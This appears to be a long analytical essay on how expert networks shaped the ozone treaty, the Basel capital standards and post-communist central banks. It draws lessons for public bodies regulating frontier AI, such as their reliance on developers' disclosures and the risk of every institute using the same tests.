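Haas tested his theory on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. This part of the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to restrict a valuable family of chemicals because of a danger that few of their officials could assess themselves. A handful of companies dominated production and employed some of the people who understood the chemicals best.

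Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom could destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, and for the next decade governments had to rely mainly on computer predictions.

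### Six reports, then one

The US National Academy of Sciences published two reports in 1976, one by a panel on the science and one by a committee on policy. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs what happened from archives and interviews. The panel predicted that CFC emissions at then-current rates would eventually destroy 2% to 20% of the ozone layer, most likely about 7%. It warned that the loss could be nearly twice its best estimate, because chemists were unsure how long one chlorine compound lasts in the stratosphere.

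The committee recommended regulation after a delay of at most two years if serious losses still looked possible, but elsewhere it recommended against deciding now to regulate. The next day, one newspaper reported that scientists backed limits on aerosols and another that they opposed a ban. Campaigners and manufacturers made tactical use of the advice, each quoting the part they liked.

British ministers received scientific advice in a different form. The government's reports of 1976 and 1979 opened with a minister's foreword and a policy summary by civil servants, and put the scientists' assessment at the back. In 1979 the scientists reported general agreement that continued emissions would destroy 5% to 20% of the ozone, but the civil servants concluded that "strict regulation is not warranted at present". Their 1976 report had compared the extra ultraviolet light to what a person gets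 by moving from the north of England to the south. Scientists in the two countries broadly agreed, but the first pages of the British reports gave little sign of it.

By the early 1980s there were six competing reports on the ozone layer, according to *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002). Robert Watson, a British chemist who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, thought that opponents of regulation were exploiting the differences between the reports. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) already had an international committee, but its members wrote each report in a single week and many were officials with little knowledge of the research.

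Watson invited Adrian Tuck of the UK Meteorological Office to work on the next American assessment. Tuck declined because a British government scientist could not easily sign an American report that might contradict British policy. Watson then persuaded the World Meteorological Organization to co-sponsor the work. Three-quarters of the resulting 1981 report's authors came from outside the United States.

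The next joint assessment, published in 1986, had more than 150 authors from 11 countries. They held over 30 chapter meetings and sent their drafts to outside reviewers. They made no policy recommendations, but every model they ran predicted that continuing to emit the two main CFCs at 1980 rates would cut ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres by about 40% or more. The three volumes had no executive summary, which Watson later called "a monstrous mistake".

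In 1985, British scientists announced a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which no model had predicted. Scientists still had no agreed explanation for it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Years later, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, defended the treaty before the US Senate, saying that it had accepted real short-term costs to prevent "speculative future dangers" (Benedick, 2005).

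Stronger evidence soon followed. Research flights over Antarctica linked the hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel led by Watson reported losses over the populated Northern Hemisphere. Earlier analysts had missed this decline because they averaged readings from all stations and seasons, while the losses varied with latitude and were worst in winter. Rowland had noticed a possible decline in records from a Swiss station and two others at high northern latitudes, and asked a graduate student, Neil Harris, to find out why the statistical analyses didn't show it.

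### Who the experts were

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and on UNEP and State Department files. Haas concludes that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected the timing and strictness of CFC rules. Its members supplied information to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individuals and took control of some decision-making channels. Haas thinks their most important effect was to change the positions of the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the situation every other government and firm faced.

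The University of Louvain's chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people Haas had in mind. At UNEP they included the executive director, Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist. In Washington they included Watson at NASA, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, and two senior State Department officials, one of them Benedick. The other Americans were mostly university scientists. Only two people on the chart worked in Europe, Paul Crutzen at a German research institute and Joseph Farman at the British Antarctic Survey, and neither held a policymaking post.

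This matches the countries' positions. The United States, where members of the group ran the relevant agencies, pressed for deep cuts, while Britain resisted. But a group that includes the officials who made the decision will almost inevitably look influential. Stronger evidence would be that scientists changed the minds of people such as Thomas and Benedick, who could have decided otherwise.

Some of the variation also had little to do with expertise. The past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers' committee wrote the first draft of the European Community's position. Haas notes that this smaller group could support stricter limits when Britain was not one of the three, although Britain could still block them in the full committee.

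### DuPont's reasons

DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but told Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for better science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's later change of mind had as much to do with profit as with evidence.

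Consumers had already damaged the CFC business. The household products maker Johnson Wax dropped CFC sprays in 1975, other large firms followed, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. American producers had too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers still sold CFCs for spray cans because their governments had rejected the American approach.

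In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, used models and assumptions similar to those of the joint international assessment to estimate the effects of rising CFC production. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. The EPA was saying publicly that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

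DuPont also expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. The difficulty of making them would keep smaller competitors out, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. Only governments could create the market, and an international treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes. Like the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, they were asking what the speaker stood to gain.

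The table lists these events, with dates from Maxwell and Briscoe, Oppenheimer and colleagues, and NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

| Period | Science | Governments | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | Molina and Rowland's hypothesis; the US academy predicts a loss of about 7% | United States bans most CFC aerosols | Opposes limits; spends about $70 million on substitutes |
| 1980–1983 | Academy's forecast falls from 16% to 2–4% | EPA proposes wider limits, then pressure fades | Stops funding its substitutes programme |
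| 1985–1986 | Ozone hole; joint international assessment | Vienna Convention, a framework without limits on CFCs | Supports an international limit |
| 1987 | Flights tie the hole to chlorine, around the time of the treaty | Montreal Protocol: production to halve by the end of the century | Supports the treaty |
| 1988 | Panel finds losses over the Northern Hemisphere | EPA calls for a total ban | Announces a full phase-out |
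| 1990 | First round of assessments under the treaty | London revisions: full phase-out by 2000 | Expands work on substitutes |

DuPont announced its phase-out within days of the March 1988 panel report, and one of its executives later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, since the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. But DuPont's chairman had said two weeks earlier that there was no evidence of a significant threat, so the panel probably affected when the company acted, even if it had already chosen to move to substitutes.

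### What would tell the explanations apart

Grundmann objects to Haas on different grounds, arguing that before the joint assessments there was no epistemic community, only a few outspoken scientists such as Rowland, whom many colleagues considered an extremist. He attributes the treaty mainly to public alarm. The New York Times ran eight articles in the weeks before the treaty, compared with two in the German press, and American campaigners were so effective in Britain that the British government asked Washington to restrain them.

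The policy scholar Edward Parson gives more credit to the 1986 assessment. In passages that Oppenheimer and colleagues quote, Parson argues that it included so many of the leading researchers that opponents had nobody of similar standing to cite against it. The assessment then influenced policy mainly through its finding that growth in CFCs would probably cause significant ozone loss. Parson also argues that the academy's 1976 committee weakened its own credibility by recommending policies. Oppenheimer and colleagues reply that the White House had asked for recommendations.

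Comparing American and British policy cannot show which factor made the American position stronger. The United States had more of Haas's experts in office, more press coverage, and producers that had already lost their aerosol business, and each of these would be expected to strengthen its position.

The timing of events offers slightly more evidence. The 1981 report did not lead to limits, so a joint assessment was not enough by itself. Profit alone doesn't seem to explain DuPont's support for a treaty either. Around 1980, prices were already poor and DuPont had identified several possible substitutes, though all were too toxic or too costly. Yet it didn't ask for a treaty then, and it cut its research when the academy's forecasts fell. This suggests the science mattered to DuPont at least as a guide to what governments would do. News of the ozone hole and the 1986 assessment came at almost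 the same time, so the timing can't show whether public alarm or scientific authority had more effect.

West Germany is a difficult case for Grundmann's argument. Its newspapers gave the issue little coverage just before the treaty, yet by May 1987 the country was already trying to eliminate CFCs by 2000, according to a Nature headline that Haas cites. However, coverage may have been heavier in other months.

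The best evidence would come from cases in which the scientific evidence conflicted with commercial interests. One such case involved HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. In 1990 DuPont hoped to use them to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might prove unacceptable, but DuPont told Congress that HCFCs were needed for the transition away from CFCs and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the most damaging ones. The company's behaviour fits the commercial account, although it didn't always get its way.

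Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives together. This seems to describe what happened accurately, although a single success can't show that each one was necessary.

### Engineers who could say what was possible

Once governments had agreed to cut CFCs, they needed to know how fast industry could replace the chemicals, and atmospheric scientists couldn't tell them. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the chemical industry's control over this knowledge "technological power". Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes. DuPont alone spent more than $45 million on the search in 1989. Officials' views of what was feasible therefore depended heavily on what the producers had chosen to develop.

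Companies' choices of substitutes also affected national positions. DuPont and two other producers expanded HCFC production while developing HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Their British rival ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. European governments, except France's, soon asked for stricter limits on HCFCs than the United States did. This is a mild form of information capture, since the firms could be honest about the technology they had while saying little about the technology they had neglected.

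The parties responded by consulting more engineers. The treaty requires them to review their controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, on the basis of expert assessments. Separate panels cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. Watson had already recruited scientists and agreed on chapters for another American-led assessment, and Tolba adopted it as the treaty's first scientific review.

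From 1988, Stephen Andersen and colleagues searched worldwide for people in industry, government, universities and campaign groups who would serve unpaid on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the panel divided its work among six technical committees, for aerosols, foams, refrigeration, solvents, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and methyl bromide, and one economics committee. Each technical committee had one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Their reports went straight to the treaty's parties, without political editing.

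Engineers from companies that used CFCs knew things that chemical producers had no reason to volunteer. DuPont had hoped to sell electronics firms a replacement for their cleaning solvent. Instead, those firms switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, which eliminated the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Such users can be a valuable second expert, in Krishna and Morgan's terms.

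Users have their own interests and may exaggerate how hard it is to change. Mixed membership lets engineers from one firm challenge another's claims, but it works less well when a whole industry wants a delay. Conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. Andersen was a senior manager at the EPA while he was the panel's founding co-chair, according to a biographical note in a paper by Andersen and Sherman.

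The scientific assessments handled the same problem more informally. Watson would not let Rowland chair one, because opponents would have dismissed the result as the work of a known advocate, but he made Rowland a lead author of the 1988 panel report. McFarland took part in the international assessments from 1986 while working for DuPont. People told him he was valuable because he "taught the decision makers in industry". Panel members were sworn to secrecy before the 1988 report, and there is no specific evidence that McFarland broke the rule. But a colleague who can explain the findings to senior managers as soon as they are public is useful to both the company and the regulator.

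### Countries with few specialists

Developing countries had done little to cause the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. But developing countries were increasing their own consumption fast enough to undermine the treaty if the large ones stayed out. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help with the costs. They also promised easier access to substitute technology, but refused to make companies license it.

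The Fund helps pay for national ozone offices as well as new equipment. Canan and colleagues count offices in 146 developing countries. Each office gives its government a few named officials who follow the treaty, collect figures on the use of controlled chemicals and deal with importers and manufacturers. UNEP's OzonAction programme connects the offices through regional networks, so that an officer without specialist colleagues can ask someone in a neighbouring country how they handled the same problem. UN development agencies and the World Bank help with projects.

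The Montreal Protocol requires much less technical expertise from a small government than most AI rules do. The science panel works out which chemicals destroy ozone, the technology panel judges which substitutes work, and the parties use these findings to set a phase-out schedule. A national ozone officer has to understand and apply the schedule, without repeating the chemistry.

UNEP (1989) summarised the first four panel reports, on science, effects, technology and economics, for a working group of governments. UNEP planned to send out the draft in a single language about six weeks before the meeting, a short time for an official without technical staff to judge whether the treaty's limits were adequate.

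How much the offices and networks added is hard to measure. Canan and her colleagues call them an "amazing success story", but several of the group helped build the system they describe. The existence of 146 offices shows only that the Fund could set them up, which is compatible with isomorphic mimicry. A fall in a country's CFC use would be better evidence, but the Fund's subsidies for new equipment or manufacturers' worldwide move to substitutes could also have caused it. To isolate the effect of the networks, an evaluator would need to compare countries that received similar money for equipment but joined the networks at different times.

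The system at least lasted. According to a Duke University timeline, the parties added another chemical to the controlled list in 1999, sped up the end of HCFCs in 2007 and agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs. HFCs barely affect ozone but strongly warm the climate, so by then governments were using the treaty for a problem it was not designed to solve. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, where Andersen now works, presents all this as a case of policymakers who "listened to science".

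### Methyl bromide

Progress was slower on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests, under the same treaty, panels and offices. The United States had a phase-out schedule with exemptions for "critical uses".

By December 2004, scientists had been assessing ozone depletion for the treaty for fifteen years, but the Congressional Research Service (2004) was still listing basic questions for members of Congress. It asked whether the evidence linking the gas to ozone loss justified stronger regulation, "or any regulation at all", whether the schedule was realistic, and whether anyone could find substitutes for every use.

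In a study summarised by Canan and colleagues, Brian Gareau argues that agricultural interests, supported by the Australian, Canadian and American governments, threatened the treaty's scientific basis as well as its momentum. A lack of expertise can't explain the American position, because the United States had led the campaign against CFCs and had more experience of the treaty's science than almost anyone.

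This counts against a strong version of Haas's theory. By the 1990s, ozone experts had permanent panels, a legal role and access to every government that had joined the treaty, so the theory predicts that they would have had more influence than in 1987. The commercial account explains this better. A chemical company could expect to profit from replacing CFCs, and the extra cost was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But a strawberry grower who loses a fumigant may lose part of the crop, and needs an alternative that suits the local soil and pests.

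Canan and colleagues point out, though, that such delays occurred in only a minority of cases and that the parties eventually corrected them. The panels may have helped by making governments defend each exemption in technical detail. An authoritative assessment apparently makes a problem harder to deny but still leaves governments plenty of room to argue that their own industries need more time.

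### How far ozone resembles frontier AI

Scholars have mostly compared ozone with climate change, and they disagree about why climate change has been harder to address. Maxwell and Briscoe point to economic incentives. A few chemical producers stood to gain from the end of CFCs, and the costs were spread thinly over their customers, but the costs of cutting greenhouse gases fall heavily on particular industries. Grundmann thinks climate scientists learned the wrong lesson from Watson when they built a single international assessment and avoided advocacy, which left the public argument to people who rejected their findings.

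In some ways frontier AI resembles the ozone case more than climate change does. A few companies make the most advanced models, employ many of the leading experts and know best what is technically feasible. Their interests also differ from one another. A developer that already pays for extensive safety tests might gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same, much as DuPont gained from a treaty that bound ICI.

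But DuPont had another product to sell. AI developers have no known substitute that offers the same abilities without the dangers, so a limit on frontier models would be a more straightforward loss for them. CFCs were also easy to define and count, and the industry had a reliable system for reporting production in tonnes. Regulators have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is.

The most important difference between ozone and frontier AI may be access to the evidence. Farman's team could measure ozone over Antarctica without asking DuPont, and other scientists could check the result with their own balloons, aircraft and satellites. A joint assessment of an unreleased AI model, including one by the UN's new scientific panel on AI, would depend largely on what the developer disclosed.

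The ozone panels also had time, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. An assessment every four years was frequent enough to keep up with them. Frontier AI changes within months, so an AI panel on the same schedule would report on models that developers had already replaced several times.

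## Historical case: central banking and bank supervision

Central bankers and bank supervisors belong to some of the most tightly knit expert networks in government. In 1988, supervisors from 12 rich countries agreed on how much capital a bank must have, largely because the United States and Britain had already reached their own agreement. In the 1990s, Western central bankers taught modern central banking to their counterparts in the former communist countries, most of whom learned quickly. Power explains much of the 1988 agreement, but it could not have taught central bankers new skills.

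### What the Basel Accord required

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in or left in the business. Losses come out of capital before they reach depositors, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. But capital is expensive, and a country that demands more of it than its neighbours puts its banks at a disadvantage.

Several banks failed in 1974, including Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National in the United States. The central bank governors of the main industrial countries responded by setting up a committee of supervisors in Basel. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually called the Basel Accord, set a minimum capital standard for international banks of 8% of risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and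 published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms, such as hidden reserves and some long-term debt.

Risk-weighting means safer assets count for less. The Accord used five weights, from 0% to 100%. Suppose a bank has $100 million in each of four assets: US government bonds, loans to Canadian banks, home mortgages and loans to companies. The Accord let supervisors weight the bonds at 0%, and it weighted the bank loans at 20%, the mortgages at 50% and the company loans at 100%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 50 + 100 = $170 million, and it needs capital equal to 8% of that, or $13.6 million. If it replaces its company loans with more government bonds, it needs only $5.6 million.

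A supervisor with a modest staff could check this calculation from a bank's accounts. It was this simple because the weights covered little except the risk that a borrower fails to pay. They left out losses from changes in interest rates, for example, and the Committee warned that capital ratios alone could be misleading. The Accord also had no legal force, so each country had to write it into its own rules.

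### Power or shared belief

Ethan Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992), published in the same journal issue as Haas's theory of epistemic communities, does not claim that the central bankers formed such a community. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s, they agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do about it. They therefore lacked the common policy project that Haas's definition requires. Kapstein attributes the eventual standard to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain.

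In 1983 the US Congress wanted stricter capital rules for American banks but feared that foreign competitors would benefit. Japanese banks, which traditionally had much less capital, controlled about an eighth of US banking assets, according to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (2024). Congress responded to the banks' complaints by tying higher requirements at home to an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute's *Dilemmas International Financial Regulation*. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a 5% minimum to his fellow governors, who rejected it.

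The Committee then worked on common rules for more than two years, although Japan, France and Germany opposed the exercise. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced their own joint standard, and later that year they brought in Japan. By December the whole Committee had agreed.

The agreement came within 11 months of the two largest financial centres acting alone, rather than out of the supervisors' discussions, which suggests that the supervisors' shared beliefs did not drive it. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, suggests that other countries followed because any bank with international ambitions wanted to do business in New York and London. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France feared that their banks would fall short of the standard there. Simmons argues that most harmonisation of financial rules in the 1980s and 1990s happened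 this way, with dominant centres deciding and everyone else adjusting.

People closer to the Committee give a friendlier account. In its own history, the Basel Committee credits a "broad consensus" on weighing assets by risk. An IMF article (1996) attributes the Committee's success partly to its small, unchanging membership, which let supervisors build working relationships and reach agreement through "mutual education and persuasion". Institutions tend to describe their own decisions as consensual, and this account does not explain the sudden progress of 1987.

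Expert knowledge helps to explain what the countries agreed on. British officials acknowledged in the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, the notice announcing the joint standard, that they had drawn on two years of work in Basel. Amrein traces the risk weights back to a European Community committee that used weights of 0%, 20% and 100% in the 1970s. Some of its members also sat on the Basel committee. The 8% minimum capital ratio was a compromise after earlier suggestions of 10% and 9%, and most banks' ratios were already between 7% and 10%. Experts had developed most of the method before governments reached a political agreement. Kapstein's earlier article, *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989), also lists growing knowledge of financial risks among the reasons that governments started talking.

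### A technique that spread by persuasion

The same committee had already spread a less famous reform, judging a bank on the combined accounts of its whole group, with little sign of coercion. It addressed a loophole of the 1970s, when a bank could escape its home country's rules by putting risky business into a foreign subsidiary, because supervisors left subsidiaries out of their calculations. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) traces the reform through central bank archives.

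Hugo Coljé of the Dutch central bank presented the idea to the Committee in October 1977. American officials already liked it, the French welcomed it, though they had barely considered the problem, and the Japanese had only just begun to think about it. The following June, a Swedish delegate said he could not convince his colleagues in Stockholm and asked for a formal report to the governors to strengthen the case. The governors endorsed such a report that December. The European Community adopted a directive on the subject in 1983.

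This looks more like the process Haas described. Specialists convinced one another, then used the Committee's authority to convince their own institutions. Swiss banks resisted the reform, and combined accounts revealed that several of them had too little capital. But no government had to accept a particular minimum level of capital, which may be why persuasion was enough.

The people who attended the Committee had learned bank supervision on the job, because no specific training existed. Drach counts 127 attendees between 1975 and 1987 and found biographies for 50 of them. Of the 34 whose education is known, 22 had studied law and 20 economics, with some overlap, and only three had a confirmed doctorate in economics. Thirteen of the 50 had also worked in the private sector. Biographies are easier to find for people who reached senior positions, so the sample may make the group look more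 accomplished than it was. Even so, it suggests that a profession can build serious expertise before formal training exists, as AI evaluators now have to do.

### Adopting a standard without the expertise behind it

The Committee wrote the Accord for banks with significant international business, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its standards. Bernard Fraser, then governor of Australia's central bank, described the pressure to adopt them in a speech that Simmons quotes, saying that banks outside the system risked looking like "somewhat inferior institutions".

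Later versions of the Accord also spread, though they were much more complicated. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) draws on a four-year study of 11 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It argues that governments adopt Basel standards, even where banks are small and have never expanded abroad, because global finance rewards countries for appearing to meet international standards. *Key findings*, from the Global Economic Governance Programme, a research group at Oxford, adds that officials also want to improve their professional standing. It describes adoption as widespread but selective, with regulators adapting the rules to local conditions.

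A small authority can sensibly copy a standard to use knowledge it could not produce itself. This becomes isomorphic mimicry, adopting the form of supervision without the ability to carry it out, if nobody on the staff can tell whether a bank's figures are right. The same problem could arise with the EU's AI Act, which many financial authorities already use as a reference for their own AI frameworks.

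### Rebuilding central banks after communism

Under communism, central banks kept accounts and supplied cash for governments and state-owned firms. After 1989 they had to control inflation, regulate new commercial banks and, in many cases, introduce a new currency. The National Bank of the Kyrgyz Republic had recently been a branch office of the Soviet central bank and had few qualified staff. Ulan Sarbanov joined it as an economist in 1993 and was its governor by the age of 31.

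By the mid-1990s, every post-communist government had passed a law that gave its central bank significant independence. About a third granted more independence than Germany had given the Bundesbank, then the model for the rest of the world. Johnson points out that this third included Armenia, Moldova and Kazakhstan as well as the Czech Republic. By 2000, all but the most repressive of these states had reasonably professional central banks.

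Juliet Johnson, in *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), credits much of this to an organised campaign by Western central bankers and the IMF. Other accounts emphasise the wish to attract foreign investors, pressure from powerful states, or imitation of the West. Johnson thinks each is partly right, but that none explains where the skills came from. A parliament can quickly pass a law making a central bank independent, but the law doesn't give the bank staff who know how to forecast inflation.

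*How Central Banks Changed the World*, an extract from Johnson's book, draws on more than 160 interviews in 17 countries, most of them conducted between 2000 and 2014, with central bankers, aid providers, policymakers and commercial bankers. Johnson looked most closely at Hungary, the Czech and Slovak Republics, Russia and Kyrgyzstan. Johnson's earlier study covered central banks in 19 countries and added surveys in four of these five countries.

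All five countries gave the Western network early and regular access, so comparing them cannot show how a central bank would have developed without the network's help. The people interviewed also had reason to think well of their own work. Johnson's comparison with other institutions in the same region is stronger. Most foreign programmes to build those institutions did far worse, under the same governments and in the same economic turmoil. Korobkin, in *The Exception that Proves the Rule*, also treats central banks as an unusual success. Central banks are therefore a poor guide to how the average training project performs. The IMF's ratings of its own projects are more useful for that purpose.

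### How techniques carried norms with them

Much of the teaching took place in dedicated centres. Austria and the IMF were the main funders of the Joint Vienna Institute (IMF, *Joint Vienna Institute Celebrates 20th Anniversary with High-Level Conference*, 2012). The Bank of England ran the Centre for Central Banking Studies. Victoria Fleming, who worked there, and Cole, a colleague from the Bank's supervision side, wrote an early progress report, *The evolution of central banking in post-communist countries*. It assesses bank restructuring, monetary and currency reform, and the modernisation of payment systems, and describes the help that established central banks gave.

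Visiting advisers then worked with local staff on the tools, and meetings at bodies such as the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements kept the two sides in touch. The newcomers needed English and economics to take part. They also met people who had run central banks for years and who all believed that a central bank's job was to keep prices stable without political interference.

The techniques are hard to teach without the beliefs. An adviser who shows a colleague how to forecast inflation also conveys that inflation is what a central bank should worry about. Johnson found that most post-communist central bankers adopted both, and that they often ended up with more in common with central bankers abroad than with other officials in their own countries. Broome (2010) similarly discusses the Joint Vienna Institute as a place that spreads ideas about economic policy.

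The Joint Vienna Institute's *JVI Program 2026* reports more than 56,000 alumni and lists 31 countries whose officials can attend. The alumni count is evidence that the institute has lasted and that governments still send people, but it doesn't measure what they learned. Many alumni also work outside central banks.

### Weak roots outside the central bank

The new practices took hold much less firmly in the rest of the state. Western advisers had simplified their model to teach it abroad, and Johnson argues that many of the central bankers they trained learned a caricature of independence. Some refused to cooperate with their own finance ministries. Monetary policy and government spending then worked against each other, which often hurt the economy and eventually weakened the independence the central bankers were trying to protect.

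Politicians had never had the same training. Johnson's *Two-track diffusion and central bank embeddedness* (2006) considers whether leaders in Hungary and the Czech Republic were responding to the rewards of joining the European Union or had been won over by persuasion and socialisation. It stresses that people in different positions experienced the process differently. A central banker who had spent months with foreign colleagues might believe in the new rules, while a minister might accept them mainly as a condition of membership.

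The difference became clear when governments had to give something up. Epstein and Johnson (2010) found that many states in the region that had readily made their central banks independent were later reluctant to meet the conditions for the euro and adopt it. They attribute the change partly to domestic politics and partly to how credible the international institutions' policies were.

Ignoring the experts was not necessarily a mistake. In *The Impact of Monetary Policy Institutional Decisions on Convergence*, Szapáry and Vonnák found that the speed at which 11 formerly communist EU members caught up had little to do with their exchange-rate regime or with joining the euro. If they are right, the politicians who hesitated lost less than many central bankers would have predicted.

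A government that sends its AI specialists on good courses could create a similar gap. The specialists might return with a view of the danger that nobody in the finance ministry or parliament shares, but they would still need both institutions to approve budgets and pass laws.

### What central banks had that AI regulators lack

Absorptive capacity is a public body's ability to take in and use outside knowledge, and it normally depends on the skills the body already has. The Kyrgyz central bank had few such skills, so something else must explain its progress. The table compares the position of the Kyrgyz and similar central banks with that of public bodies that deal with frontier AI today.

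| Condition | Post-communist central banks | Public bodies dealing with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wealthy central banks and the IMF spent millions on training; central banks also usually earn their own income | Good in London, tighter in Brussels, often poor in financial authorities in developing countries |
| Independence | Strong in law by the mid-1990s | Limited: the AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the UK institute is part of a ministry |
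| Staff | Young recruits who could learn economics on the job | Few specialists, whom AI companies can pay many times more |
| Shared curriculum | Standard economics and one accepted model of a central bank | No agreed syllabus or measures of risk |
| Teachers | Other central banks | A few government institutes and academics; much of the expertise is inside the companies |

Independence probably helped central banks learn, as well as set interest rates. A body that controls its own budget and pay can send staff abroad for months and keep them when they return. It can also take advice that a minister would dislike. AI regulators could get some of these benefits without full independence, as the UK institute has through its exemptions from normal hiring rules.

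A shared curriculum is the condition that donors could most easily try to supply. Central bankers had material for theirs because by 1990 they broadly agreed on what a central bank was for and how it should work. Specialists in frontier AI still disagree about how to show that a model is safe, and their best tests can become outdated in months. A course written now would have to teach people how to question a test, since any particular test might not last.

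Who teaches regulators may matter most. The Western central bankers who taught bank supervisors in the 1990s had strong opinions, but they did not work for the banks their students would supervise. A regulator that learns about AI from developers gets both its training and its facts from companies with a stake in its decisions. Government institutes that test models themselves are the closest equivalent to those central banks, but very few exist.

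### Shared errors and the 2008 crisis

A close network can spread mistakes as efficiently as skills. In the 1990s, central bankers largely agreed that they should focus on stable prices, and they gave bank supervision much less attention. Johnson describes their help with supervision as inconsistent, inadequate and badly coordinated. Financial crises in 1997–98 and 2007–08 exposed the results, both in rich countries and in the countries whose central bankers they had trained.

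Critics also blamed the rules. Jeric's *Managing risks, preventing crises* cites the Turner Review, the British regulator's 2009 inquiry, which concluded that the crisis had called into question the belief in efficient, rational markets behind earlier regulation. It also quotes Mario Draghi, later president of the European Central Bank, who named the shortcomings of Basel II among the major factors in the crisis. Basel II, the 2004 revision of the Accord, let large banks estimate risk with their own models, so supervisors came to rely on calculations by the banks they supervised.

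Even the simpler Accord of 1988 shows how a common rule can lead everyone to make the same mistake at once. The Committee gave home mortgages a 50% weight because losses on them had been very low in most countries, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages, half of what it needed for company loans. If house prices fell everywhere and past losses stopped being a good guide, every bank under the rule would have too little capital at the same time. If countries had set their own weights, they would still have made mistakes, but the mistakes would have differed from country to country.

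Defenders of the network can fairly reply that part of the failure came from too little agreement. Johnson notes that established central bankers had no common view on how to supervise commercial banks, or even on whether central banks should do it, so they had no model to export. However, their agreement on price stability was a large part of why they never developed such a model. Criticism of Basel II should also take into account that American banks had barely begun to apply it when the crisis started.

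Another defence is that experts correct themselves, as Haas expected an epistemic community to do. If central bankers were such a community, they were slow to do so. The crises of 1997–98 revealed the dangers of weak supervision, but the old consensus lasted another decade. Central bankers rethought their priorities after 2008, and the Basel Committee wrote a new accord.

The strongest argument for the network is that its students started with so little expertise. Johnson argues that without outside help, building competent central banks would have taken much longer and might not have worked. For the Kyrgyz central bank in 1993, flawed advice from experienced people was probably better than none. Such advice was riskier for countries that already had their own experts and stopped listening to those who disagreed.

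The small, stable membership that the IMF praised makes it easier for members to persuade each other, but also to go for years without hearing a serious objection. Ten supervisors who have taken the same course and use the same formula provide little more assurance than one. National AI institutes would have this problem if they all relied on the same tests. Suppose they all check a model for hacking skills with the same set of exercises, which misses a method the model can use. All the institutes would report the same reassuring result, and a regulator that counted them as independent opinions would be far too confident.

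## Controlled experiments on giving research to policymakers

Researchers can't separate the influence of experts from that of power and commercial interests in the histories of the ozone treaty and the central banks. A randomised trial avoids much of this problem by choosing at random which offices receive a briefing. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the briefing is the likely cause. Several teams have run such trials with American legislators and Brazilian mayors. They measured outcomes ranging from clicks on a link to policies in use two years later, and a small effect on policy may matter more than a large one on clicks.

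### Attention

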